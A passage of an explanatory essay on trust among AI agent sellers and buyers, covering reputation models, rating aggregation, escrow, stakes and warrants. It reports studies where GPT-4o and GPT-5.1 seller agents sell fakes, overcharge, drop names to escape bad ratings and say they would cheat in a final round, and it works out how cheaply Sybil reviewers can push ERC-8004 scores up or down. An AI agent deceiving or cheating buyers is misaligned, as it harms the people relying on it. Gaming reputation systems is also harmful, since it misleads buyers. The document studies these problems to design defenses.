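Klein and Leffler make the same argument about firms. If buyers know when a firm will close, no premium is large enough to keep it honest. If they know only that every firm closes eventually, paying the premium can still be worthwhile, although some buyers will deal with a firm in its last round and lose their money.

An AI agent's last round may be easy to predict, for instance if its budget runs out on a fixed date or its model's provider has announced a withdrawal date. If only the owner knows the date, other trade can continue as normal, and the last customers bear the loss if the agent cheats. The prospect of selling the agent's name gives the owner a reason to stay honest, as does a deposit returned only after customers have checked the last job.

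### Cashing in a reputation

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can cheat, drop its name and start again. Its reputation has two parts, both measured from 0 to 1. The reputation level *F* is how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity *M* is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine *v*, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the simulations, *v* = √(*F* × *M*), so an agent with a reputation level of 0.95 has a *v* of about 0.22 if its maturity is 0.05, and about 0.87 if its maturity is 0.8.

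The table shows the other quantities, with made-up values for the coding agent. One period is a month, and a volume of 1 means $1,000 of business.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| f | Fee an honest agent earns, as a share of its business | 0.1 |
| θ | Share of its business the agent could steal | 0.6 |
| κR | Cost of resetting its identity | 0.2, or $200 |
| κS | Stake it forfeits for cheating, as a share of its business | 0 or 0.3 |
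| a | Monthly cost of tying up each dollar of the stake | 0.05 |

An agent that cheats this month takes θ*v*, forfeits a stake of κS*v* and pays κR to start again. An honest agent earns f*v* and pays aκS*v* to keep its stake in place. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work, cheating brings in more this month if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]*v* − κR > 0.

Without a stake, this becomes 0.5*v* > 0.2, so cheating pays at once when *v* is above 0.4. At $300 of business a month, the agent could steal $180, which would not cover the $200 reset. At $1,000, it could steal $600 and keep $400 after the reset, compared with an honest fee of $100. With a stake of 0.3, cheating pays at once only when *v* is above about 0.93. With a stake of about 0.316, cheating never pays at once, because *v* cannot be more than 1. In practice, the threshold would be somewhat lower at every stake, since a cheat also saves the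 effort of doing the job properly.

This calculation leaves out future income. It would still be correct if the agent could win back its old volume immediately under a new name, because its future income would then be the same whether or not it cheated. If rebuilding takes time, cheating becomes less attractive. At $1,000 a month and with no stake, the agent gains $300 more by cheating now than by staying honest. Three months without its $100 fee would cancel that gain. How quickly buyers come to trust a new name can therefore matter more than the cost of creating one.

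### Worth keeping and worth stealing

Gatta and colleagues account for future income with a discount factor β, the value today of a dollar the agent will receive next period. A factor of 0.95 describes a patient agent, while 0.7 might describe one with a 30% chance each month of losing its business for reasons other than cheating. Gatta and colleagues derive an exact formula for the extreme case in which an agent's reputation changes only if it cheats. The table applies this formula to the coding agent with no stake, assuming that a new name brings in only $10 of business a month.

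| β | Monthly business | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $500 | $1,000 | $119 |
| 0.95 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $419 |
| 0.7 | $500 | $167 | $102 |
| 0.7 | $1,000 | $333 | $402 |

The patient agent stays honest with either $500 or $1,000 of monthly business, even though cheating would bring in more this month. The impatient agent is honest at $500 but cheats at $1,000. A better reputation brings in more business, and each extra dollar of monthly business adds 60 cents to what the agent could steal and 10 cents to its monthly fees. At the impatient agent's discount factor of 0.7, those future fees are worth only 33 cents today, so a better reputation makes it less trustworthy. At the patient agent's discount factor of 0.95, they are worth $2, which is more than it could gain by stealing.

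In general, without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the value today of all the fees on one dollar of monthly business. Even then, the agent won't necessarily cheat. But a buyer who treats a long, spotless record as proof of safety should also ask how much other customers are entrusting to the same agent, since they could all lose their money at once.

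The exact formula probably overstates the appeal of honesty, because it assumes a new name never earns more than its initial $10 a month. In practice, earnings recover, and if they do so quickly, the answer moves back towards the threshold of 0.4.

It also matters whether cheats have to give up their old names. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is more tempting if the agent can keep its name and accept a lower rating, because it keeps its long record. Suppose each month's feedback makes up 1% of the score. A month of theft then lowers *F* by 1%, so the agent loses about half a percent of its business under the square-root rule. Having to start again is a much heavier punishment. Easy identity resets are therefore a problem, but a cheat may lose even less in a market that averages a theft into years of good ratings.

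### What a stake adds

A much smaller stake may be enough when the calculation includes future income. The impatient agent with $1,000 of monthly business would cheat without a stake, but a $100 stake makes honesty worth slightly more than cheating, at $317 against $302. If only a single month counted, the stake would have to be about $316.

Stakes are less useful when tying up money is expensive. A cheat loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays every month to keep it in place. If a is greater than 1 − β, those payments add up to more than the stake, and raising the stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat in the extreme case with the exact formula, but they assume that the cost of the stake never uses up the whole fee. They leave open what happens when it does,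 and a very large stake might then drive honest agents to cheat or leave.

They also solved the full model numerically, with reputations that change over time and agents that choose how much effort to put into their work. An agent could steal 70% of its business, earned a fee of 6% and paid 0.05 to reset its identity. Cheating was the best choice for a smaller range of reputations when stakes were higher or agents were more patient, and generally also when cheats had to start under a new name. The exact formula was very accurate when reputations changed by about 0.1% each period. With the values above, no stake and a discount factor of 0.9, it gives a cheating threshold at a volume of about 0.45, while comparing a single period's income gives 0.08. As reputations changed faster, the formula became less reliable and temptation no longer always rose with reputation.

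These results come from theory and simulation, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data from a market of AI agents. The model also assumes that feedback is predictable and that nobody fakes ratings. Its most useful numbers would be hard to measure, because an owner's patience is private and the stealable share depends on how each customer pays.

Stakes have another drawback even if every agent is honest. Gatta and colleagues find that a higher stake leads honest agents to put the same or less effort into their work, because the cost of the stake makes extra business less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Effort also tends to fall as an agent's rating rises, since there is less to gain from improving it, and to rise as the agent's record grows longer, because a good rating then attracts more business.

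Buyers can also limit how much an agent can steal. If the accounting firm pays for a large job in instalments and checks each part before paying for the next, the agent never holds much of the firm's money at once. In the example, lowering θ from 0.6 to 0.3 removes the immediate gain from cheating at every volume. A stake of 0.316 does the same, but it requires the agent to lock up money.

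## How ratings are collected, combined and manipulated

Reputation deters cheating only if future customers find out how an agent behaved. In an open market, that depends on earlier customers reporting honestly and on someone combining their reports into a score buyers can use.

### Who leaves a rating

Ratings mostly help people other than the rater. The accounting firm already knows whether its invoice program works, so it would pay a fee to post a rating on a blockchain and get nothing in return. The owner of a bad agent, however, gains from every false rating they post. An open register is therefore likely to collect too few honest ratings and many false ones. The first draft of ERC-8004, which Ethereum published in August 2025, mentioned incentives to leave feedback only as a possible later addition.

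Most registered agents have no ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, counted 34,019 agents registered on Ethereum's main network by 9 June 2026. About 95% had no reviewer, and only 35 had more than four. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and registered agents rarely rated one another. But AI agents can also use ordinary accounts, and many deals are not recorded on the blockchain, so these figures may well understate how much agents trade.

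Customers may also rate a job too early. If the invoice program garbles foreign invoices and the firm notices a month later, the firm can revoke its good rating, but it has little reason to bother. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 accounts, and nobody had revoked any of them.

### From reports to a score

The simplest score is the share of good reports, but this gives an agent with one good report a perfect 100%. The beta method, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, corrects for this by adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one:

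score = (good + 1) / (all + 2)

With 8 good reports and 2 bad ones, the coding agent scores 9/12, or 0.75. With 80 good and 20 bad, it scores about 0.79, closer to the 80% of reports that are good, because there is more evidence. The score is the expected success rate given the reports, assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any arrived. Under the same assumption, the standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is about 0.12 after the 10 reports and 0.04 after the 100.

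A newcomer scores 0.5, so when names are free, an agent with 2 good reports and 6 bad ones can raise its score from 0.3 to 0.5 by taking a new name. The method also assumes that the reports are honest. A hundred false good reports would raise the coding agent's score from 0.75 to 0.97.

FIRE, which Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt developed for markets of software agents, keeps different kinds of evidence apart. The purchasing agent uses its own experience with the seller, reports from witnesses it has asked, and references that the seller supplies from past customers. It can also apply general rules, such as trusting agents that belong to the same company. Each kind of evidence *k* produces a trust value *T*, which the buyer multiplies by a weight *w* for how much it values that kind of evidence and by a reliability *r*, which depends on how many reports there are and how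 well they agree:

trust = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ*T*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Suppose the purchasing agent's own experience gives the seller a rating of 0.9, witnesses give 0.6 and references give 1.0. The agent gives these sources weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. Their reliabilities are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the first being low because the agent has dealt with the seller only twice. The combined rating is about 0.77. References are easy to get because the seller benefits from providing them, but it will naturally pick its happiest customers. The original version of FIRE assumed that witnesses tell the truth.

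Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tackled the question of whose reports to believe. They were working on file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered requests with fake files. In EigenTrust, each member counts its good downloads from every other member, subtracts the bad ones and treats negative totals as zero. It then scales the results so that its trust in others adds up to 1, which stops anyone from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the share of member *i*'s trust that goes to member *j*, then *j*'s score is

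*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + … + *c*ₙⱼ*t*ₙ) + *a**p*ⱼ

The expression in the second pair of brackets weights each rater's opinion by the rater's own score. The last term gives a fixed share *a* of all trust to a few "pre-trusted" members chosen in advance.

Suppose S is the only pre-trusted member and *a* is 0.2. S gives three quarters of its trust to A and a quarter to B, while A and B trust only each other. X and Y secretly belong to one cheat and also trust only each other. The scores are 0.20 for S, 0.42 for A and 0.38 for B. X and Y score zero because nobody else trusts them. If X then serves A well once and A moves a tenth of its trust to X, the cheat's two identities will together hold 14% of all trust. They pass the trust they receive back and forth, so they would end up with all of it if there were no pre-trusted member.

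Kamvar and colleagues therefore call pre-trusted members essential and suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers. In simulations with such members, only about 10% of downloads were fake even when malicious members acting separately made up 70% of the network, and most of those fake downloads resulted from good members' mistakes. But members also calculate one another's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with more than 40% of the identities could corrupt the results. One owner could do this with enough Sybil identities, so they suggest an entry cost.

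A problem also arose without any cheating. When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring source, one member came to attract nearly all the requests it could answer. Early luck decided which member this was, so it differed between runs of the experiment. Choosing sources in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of picking a member whose score was zero, spread the work much more evenly and let newcomers build a record.

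### What Sybil identities can fake

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no useful symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the traders' names. Giving everyone the same score is symmetric and resists Sybil identities, but it doesn't help buyers choose between traders.

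In the proof, an attacker invents a copy of the entire market, with a fake counterpart for every trader and a fake copy of every rating. The best-rated trader then has a counterpart in the same position. A symmetric function has to give both the same score, so the attacker owns an identity that ties for first place.

This rules out a single public score that is calculated from the ratings alone and cannot be faked with Sybil identities. Sybil identities can fake averages, beta scores that count everybody's reports equally, and the scores from any other symmetric function, however sophisticated. A function can avoid this problem only by treating some traders differently from the start. It can begin from a trusted group, which acts as a small central authority, or from the buyer's own experience, in which case each buyer sees different scores.

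Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric functions are safe, but asymmetry alone is not enough. EigenTrust is asymmetric because of its pre-trusted members, but in the example above, inventing Y still raised X's score from about 3% to 8%.

Safety also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker may not need a high score if many low-scoring identities can each collect a $100 advance. *MeritRank* (2022) examined three methods that earlier researchers had considered tolerant of Sybil identities and found all three vulnerable. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

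### Starting from the buyer's own payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores a seller using past payments, starting with the buyer's own. Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a coding agent and has already paid a translation service $4. A second buyer has paid the translation service and the coding agent $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. These payments link the purchasing agent to the coding agent through buyers who use the same translation service. The score is the most that could flow from the purchasing agent to the coding agent if each payment were a pipe with a capacity equal to the amount paid. Here it is 4, because everything has to pass through the purchasing agent's own $4 payment. An amplified version counts that payment once for each of the two other buyers, which raises the score to 8.

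An attacker can create any number of fake buyers and have them pay its own agent, losing only transaction fees. But to connect those buyers to the purchasing agent, the attacker must pay the translation service, and it can't recover that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that a false score of *m* dollars costs the attacker at least *m* dollars, however many identities it uses.

They tested this on x402 payments, using data on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. The table compares three ways of ranking providers, and its last column shows the cost of putting a fake provider at the top of all 813 buyers' lists. These buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

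| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's actual next provider first | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

When payments are counted, only first place is expensive to fake, because it would take about 12.8 million fake payments, each with its own fee. A place in the top 25 cost $310. The amplified flow is about as accurate as counting buyers who share a provider, and 23 times as expensive to attack. Large buyers are still exposed. The biggest had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291.

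The accuracy figures measure whether the method predicted what buyers chose, not whether they were satisfied. Half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, so a disappointed customer who never came back counts in the provider's favour. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker could get around this by first running a cheap, honest service, since its fake buyers could then pay that service and the attacker would keep the money. A buyer that has never paid anyone gets no scores.

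*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit what buyers can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer gives a good report, and a bad report uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a cheat's identities, the cheat can put at most $20 of buyers' money at risk at any time, even with 10,000 identities. The network starts from a set of honest agents called TrustRoots, so it too has a small centre. Approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $100 job but not for a one-cent purchase.

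Another draft Ethereum standard would let an agent publicly record whom it endorses, and whom it refuses to rely on even if others endorse them.

### The ratings on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the ratings on ERC-8004 are good enough to base a decision on, and found that they met none of four conditions. The conditions were that the ratings that go into a score measure the same thing on the same scale, that a few false ratings cannot move the score very far, that each rating comes from a real deal, and that manipulating a score costs more than it can bring in.

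Ratings don't share a common scale because reviewers can enter almost any number and choose their own label for it. On Ethereum, the middle half of the ratings labeled "review" ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers were scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 entries were revenue figures, typically around 1,600, which can't be meaningfully averaged with ratings out of 100.

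A plain average is also easy to move. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating of *x* changes the mean to (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). To reach a target *t*, an attacker therefore submits

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. To bring that average down to zero with a single false rating, the attacker submits 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The contract accepts this number because its limit is 10^38. The same formula can be used to raise a bad agent's score.

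Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 slows the attack. With this limit, raising the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with 10 ratings averaging 40 would need 50 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. The attack is easier on most agents because they have so few ratings. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

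Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, cite neither a payment nor a task as evidence of a deal. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. The few ratings that do cite a payment are no more reliable, because nobody checks the claim.

To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and flagged groups that led back to the same source.

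| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some flagged reviewers may be honest, because accounts with the same source of money can have different owners. A platform might fund its users' accounts, for example. But much of the flagged reviewers' behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents.

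Ratings flagged as false did not always help the agents that received them. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this activity may be automated filler rather than an attempt to promote anyone. It looks more deliberate on Ethereum, because 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service to sell had ratings from flagged reviewers.

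A false rating costs about a quarter of a cent, so it can be profitable even if it brings in little income. The median paid agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it, 259 times the cost of a false rating. The comparison is rough, because a false rating does not bring in all of an agent's income.

### Can the ratings be repaired?

The standard's designers expected people to manipulate ratings. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a customer to leave feedback when it accepted the job. A later draft from Ethereum kept a form of authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. It warned that fake customers could still inflate an agent's reputation. The contracts now in use neither require authorisation nor limit scores to that range. Anyone except an agent's owner or an authorised operator can rate the agent, and an owner can get around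 that rule by opening another account.

Instead, the standard relies on buyers to filter the ratings. To get an average from the contract, a buyer has to list the reviewers it wants to include, and it can also select ratings by label. This fits Cheng and Friedman's result, since the buyer's list makes the score asymmetric. Knowing whom to list is difficult. The designers expected other services to work out which reviewers are reliable, and some companies already publish their own scores. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, for example, combines feedback, validation, resistance to Sybil identities and reliability into a weighted average. If most buyers rely on one such company, it will have much of a platform's power to decide who gets work.

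Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard itself:

- Each label should have a fixed unit and range, and there should be one standard label for an overall rating.
- The contract should use a median or trimmed mean and limit how much any reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
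- Influence over a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example through a deposit that a reviewer can lose.
- A default filter should group reviewers by their source of money or verified identity and cap each group's influence.

Fixing the scales would help immediately, but the other changes work only in combination. Using a median limits the effect of a single extreme rating, but an attacker could still bring the most-rated agent's median down to zero with about 1,550 false ratings, which would cost around $4 on Base. Even with proof of payment, an owner can pay its own agent through another account and lose only the fee, which averages 1.7 cents for x402. Grouping reviewers by their source of money makes this harder until owners learn to fund each account separately. The deposit is probably the strongest of these measures because lying would cost reviewers money, but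 somebody has to decide which ratings are false.

### Good at one job, untested at another

Even honest ratings can mislead if they describe different work from the job being filled. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, give the example of a security audit for a program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging jobs with 88% success, and 30 security audits with 85% success according to expert reviewers. If the buyer pools all the jobs, the beta method gives the first agent about 0.92 and the newer one about 0.86. If the buyer counts only expert-reviewed audits, the first agent has none and scores 0.5, while the newer one scores about 0.83.

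AgentReputation would keep a separate record, called a reputation card, for each type of work. Each entry includes the task, the result, the date, how somebody checked the work and how strong that check was. Expert review counts for more than an automated scan, and recent results count for more than old ones. Rules based on the card then determine which jobs an agent can have, how much data it can see, how closely its work is checked and how large a deposit it must put down. The first agent might be turned down for the audit or accepted only with a large deposit, but it could build a security record by starting with smaller audits.

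Nobody has yet tested the AgentReputation design in a market. It needs a common way to describe different checks and a way to measure their strength, but neither exists. Agents may learn to pass familiar tests without being good at the work, and a dishonest checker could approve a friend's agent. Chishti and colleagues suggest changing the tests regularly and assigning checkers at random.

Separate cards also hold less evidence each. An agent with 100 jobs spread evenly over 20 types of work has only five results per card, so it is nearly a newcomer at everything. Broader categories provide more evidence but can hide important differences. Under a category as broad as "accounting software", the coding agent might have dozens of good reports from firms that never handle foreign currency.

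## Escrow, stakes and warranties

Even an accurate record of the coding agent's past jobs won't get the accounting firm its $100 back if this job goes wrong. Without a platform, a smart contract can hold the payment, and the seller can put up a stake. Both arrangements work for a seller with no history and an unknown owner, but somebody still has to decide whether the work was good.

### One job in escrow

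Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, drafted an Ethereum standard for holding an agent's payment in escrow. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The invoice job would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent creates the job. It names the coding agent as provider, chooses an evaluator, describes the work and sets a deadline.
2. The two agents agree on $100, and the purchasing agent pays it into the contract. It can no longer withdraw the money on its own.
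3. The coding agent writes the program and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the program. If it accepts, the contract pays the coding agent, minus any fees. If it rejects, the contract refunds the firm.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a full refund.

If the evaluator is honest and competent, this solves the prisoner's dilemma, because the coding agent earns nothing by sending junk and the firm cannot withhold payment for good work.

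The deadline favours the buyer, however, because if the evaluator does nothing, the firm gets its money back even though the coding agent has delivered. The firm can also act as its own evaluator, which is cheap but lets it reject a good program and keep using it. On the forum page for *ERC-8183*, one developer asked why a client that has appointed an outside evaluator cannot release the money itself when it is satisfied. That would be quicker in the usual case, where nobody disagrees, and it could not hurt the seller.

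Escrow of this kind can also have a central operator. In Crapis and colleagues' sample program, an administrator can replace the code. The administrator can also raise the fees to as much as 100% of the payment, even after the client has paid in. The draft requires the client to state the price it expects when it pays, so that the seller cannot raise the price at the last moment, but the sample program omits this check. A developer could fix all of this, but an agent using someone else's escrow contract has to read the code or trust whoever runs it.

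### What x402 leaves open

x402 is faster and simpler than escrow because nobody holds the money. Suppose the purchasing agent wants ten cents' worth of exchange rates. Once the seller's server has quoted a price, the agent signs a payment, and the server passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain but, as Cloudflare explains, never holds the funds. The whole exchange takes seconds.

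*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both sides are at risk because payment and delivery are still separate steps. The seller does the work before the payment is final, so it may not get paid. It sends the result only after the payment has gone through, so the buyer may pay and receive nothing. The facilitator does not check whether the seller did the work, and according to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), the buyer cannot verify that the facilitator is behaving correctly.

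A cheated buyer has little recourse. Coinbase says that x402's standard payments are irreversible and allow no chargebacks, which protects sellers from fraudulent reversals but means buyers must choose carefully whom they pay. Buyers get a refund only if the seller sends the money back. MPP's *Refunds* describes the same arrangement for a rival payment protocol. An extension called x402r adds escrow, a period in which buyers can ask for a refund, and an arbiter for disputes. But the refund period has to be long enough for the buyer to find the fault. If the accounting firm processes foreign invoices once a month, the coding agent would have to wait at least a month for its money.

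Li and colleagues propose using cryptography to tie payment to delivery. The buyer gives the seller an incomplete signature. The seller needs a secret number to complete it, and completing it reveals the number to the buyer. If that number also unlocks the result, the seller cannot collect the money without handing over the result. A secure chip confirms that the agreed program produced the result. Their prototype answered requests in about a third of a second. Like the proofs in Xu's example, this method would suit the exchange rates but not the invoice program.

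For now, x402 carries little trade that would need such protection. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. They classified 21% of the payments as fictitious, meaning the money went in a closed loop, and another 64% as transfers within a group of linked accounts. Some of the linked accounts may belong to legitimate platforms that manage wallets for their users. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service they could name, although up to $20.3 million might have been genuine trade. They also matched Coinbase's catalogue of services to 624 recipients of payments on Base, whose median total earnings were $3.96.

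### What a deposit adds

Under escrow alone, a seller whose junk is rejected loses only the cost of making it, so sending junk may be worth trying if the evaluator sometimes misses bad work. With the earlier costs of $80 for a good invoice program and $20 for junk, honest work earns $20 on a $100 job. If the evaluator accepts junk with probability *m*, junk earns 100*m* − 20 on average, which is more than $20 when *m* is above 40%. If the seller also has to deposit $100 and loses it when the evaluator rejects the work, junk earns more than honest work only when *m* is above 70%.

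Blockchains already use deposits in this way. The operators who maintain Ethereum each deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and lose some of it if they sign two conflicting versions of the record. Software can do the slashing without human judgment because the two signatures prove the offence, but a bad invoice program rarely leaves such clear evidence.

A deposit also protects buyers poorly if it covers many jobs at once. An agent with a single $100 deposit and fifty customers could cheat all fifty and lose only $100. A warrant avoids this because it is a stake attached to one claim, such as "this program handles foreign currencies". A buyer who finds that the claim is false can challenge it and win the stake.

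But each job needs its own stake, so if the coding agent has twenty jobs in progress and a $100 warrant on each, it needs $2,000 on deposit. A large software company can spare that, but a student with an equally good agent may not be able to. The typical seller in Coinbase's catalogue has not earned enough through x402 in total to cover even one such warrant. An insurer could put up the money for small sellers, but it would first want to check who they are and how good their work is, which is part of the screening a platform does.

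### A market of AI traders

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market with ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers. All ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Prices were fixed. In each of ten rounds, sellers decided what to make and how to advertise it, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

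| | Good product | Poor product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4 | $2 |
| Price if advertised as such | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by selling a poor product as a good one. The deceived buyer lost $4. One version of the market had only ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of good quality with an $8 warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would win the $8 if it was false.

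If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of false claims, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honest work when *p* is more than one quarter. In general, lying pays less than honest work when *p* exceeds the seller's saving from doing bad work divided by the stake. On the invoice job, where delivering junk saves the coding agent $60, a $100 warrant works if buyers successfully challenge more than 60% of false claims. With a $240 warrant, the threshold falls to 25%.

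Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market five times. The table shows averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Good products sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain (value minus price) | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants cut fake sales by more than two thirds and nearly doubled the buyers' gain. Most of the added gain came from sellers making more good products, which was worth about $594 to buyers. The reduction in fakes saved them about $127.

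The comparison is somewhat biased against ratings, however. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. A seller interested only in profit would have sold only fakes in the ratings-only market. GPT-4o was more honest than that, and fakes made up only about 13% of sales. In a market where buyers avoid badly rated sellers, ratings would presumably work better and warrants would add less.

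It is also unclear whether any seller lost a stake. The 14 remaining fakes earned their sellers $84, or exactly $6 each, which is the profit from a lie that nobody successfully challenges. Perhaps those fakes had no warrants, or buyers did not challenge them. Either way, the results suggest that the threat of losing a stake can deter lying, but they are little evidence of how well challenges work.

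The simulation also did not test whether sellers could afford the stakes. Each seller had $18 a round, enough to make four good products and earn $16. If the stakes came out of this budget, a seller could make only one good product with a warrant, spending $12 on the product and its stake, and three poor ones to sell honestly. That would earn $7, less than the $9 from making nine poor products and selling them honestly. Stakes that use up working capital can therefore drive good work out of the market. Sellers in the warrant market made between three and four good products a round, so if most of these had warrants, the stakes cannot have come out of the production budget.

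### What the sellers said they would do

Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in a ratings-only market how they would act in five hypothetical situations. Every seller said every time that it would sell poor quality in the last round. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would drop a badly rated identity and return under a new one, and in 43%, they said they would exploit buyers before any ratings existed. They were less likely to say they would cut prices to build a reputation quickly (23%) or take advantage of the delay before bad ratings appeared (16%).

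These answers probably overstate what the sellers would have planned unprompted. In the question about the last round, sellers were told that their reputation was about to be deleted and that poor quality would maximise their profit. In the question about returning, they were told that they had already committed fraud and collected many bad reviews. But sellers did act on the idea, with about eleven identity resets per run in a market of ten sellers.

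### Under pressure

In further runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers message one another and posted bad financial news in the sellers' channel. The table shows the average number of fakes sold.

| News posted to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants made little difference after news of a price war, and the gap between 9.8 and 8.0 is well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. That is plausible, but the simulation fixed prices, and margins did not change. The sellers reacted only to a message about a price war, so a real one might have a larger effect.

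Ratings-only markets also had far fewer fakes in these runs than in the main comparison, where the average was 45.8. This is surprising if financial pressure encourages cheating. Sellers in the main comparison could not talk to one another, so communication may have made sellers in these runs more honest. With only five runs per condition, the direction of the warrant effect is more reliable than its size.

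### A newer model

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, in a market that resembles car repair. Four buyers each have a small or a large problem, and only the four sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only small problems, while an expensive one fixes both. A dishonest seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

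When the agents met only once and no rules applied, sellers with no stated goal always intended to do this. Buyers stayed away and the market collapsed. A liability rule that required sellers to fix the problem brought every buyer back. Sellers without instructions to care about others still overcharged when they could, but buyers got what they needed.

Over sixteen rounds, most buyers entered even without the rule, because sellers cut their prices. The table shows how often sellers left a large problem unfixed, alongside results from an earlier experiment on people. "Reputation" here means that a buyer could recognise a seller it had used before, but could not see other buyers' experiences.

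| Sellers | No reputation | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The sellers' instructions mattered much more than reputation. But owners write those instructions privately, so a buyer in an open market cannot assume that a seller's agent has been told to deal fairly. Sellers told to maximise the joint payoff also lost money on average, which few owners would accept for long.

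Buyers contributed to the problem by choosing sellers mainly on price and repeatedly returning to ones that had cheated them. They were not suspicious of low prices, though Klein and Leffler's argument implies they should have been. When sellers were self-interested, buyers who could recognise them earned a total of $55 per market, compared with $160 for those who could not. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers who could recognise them earned more ($184 against $103).

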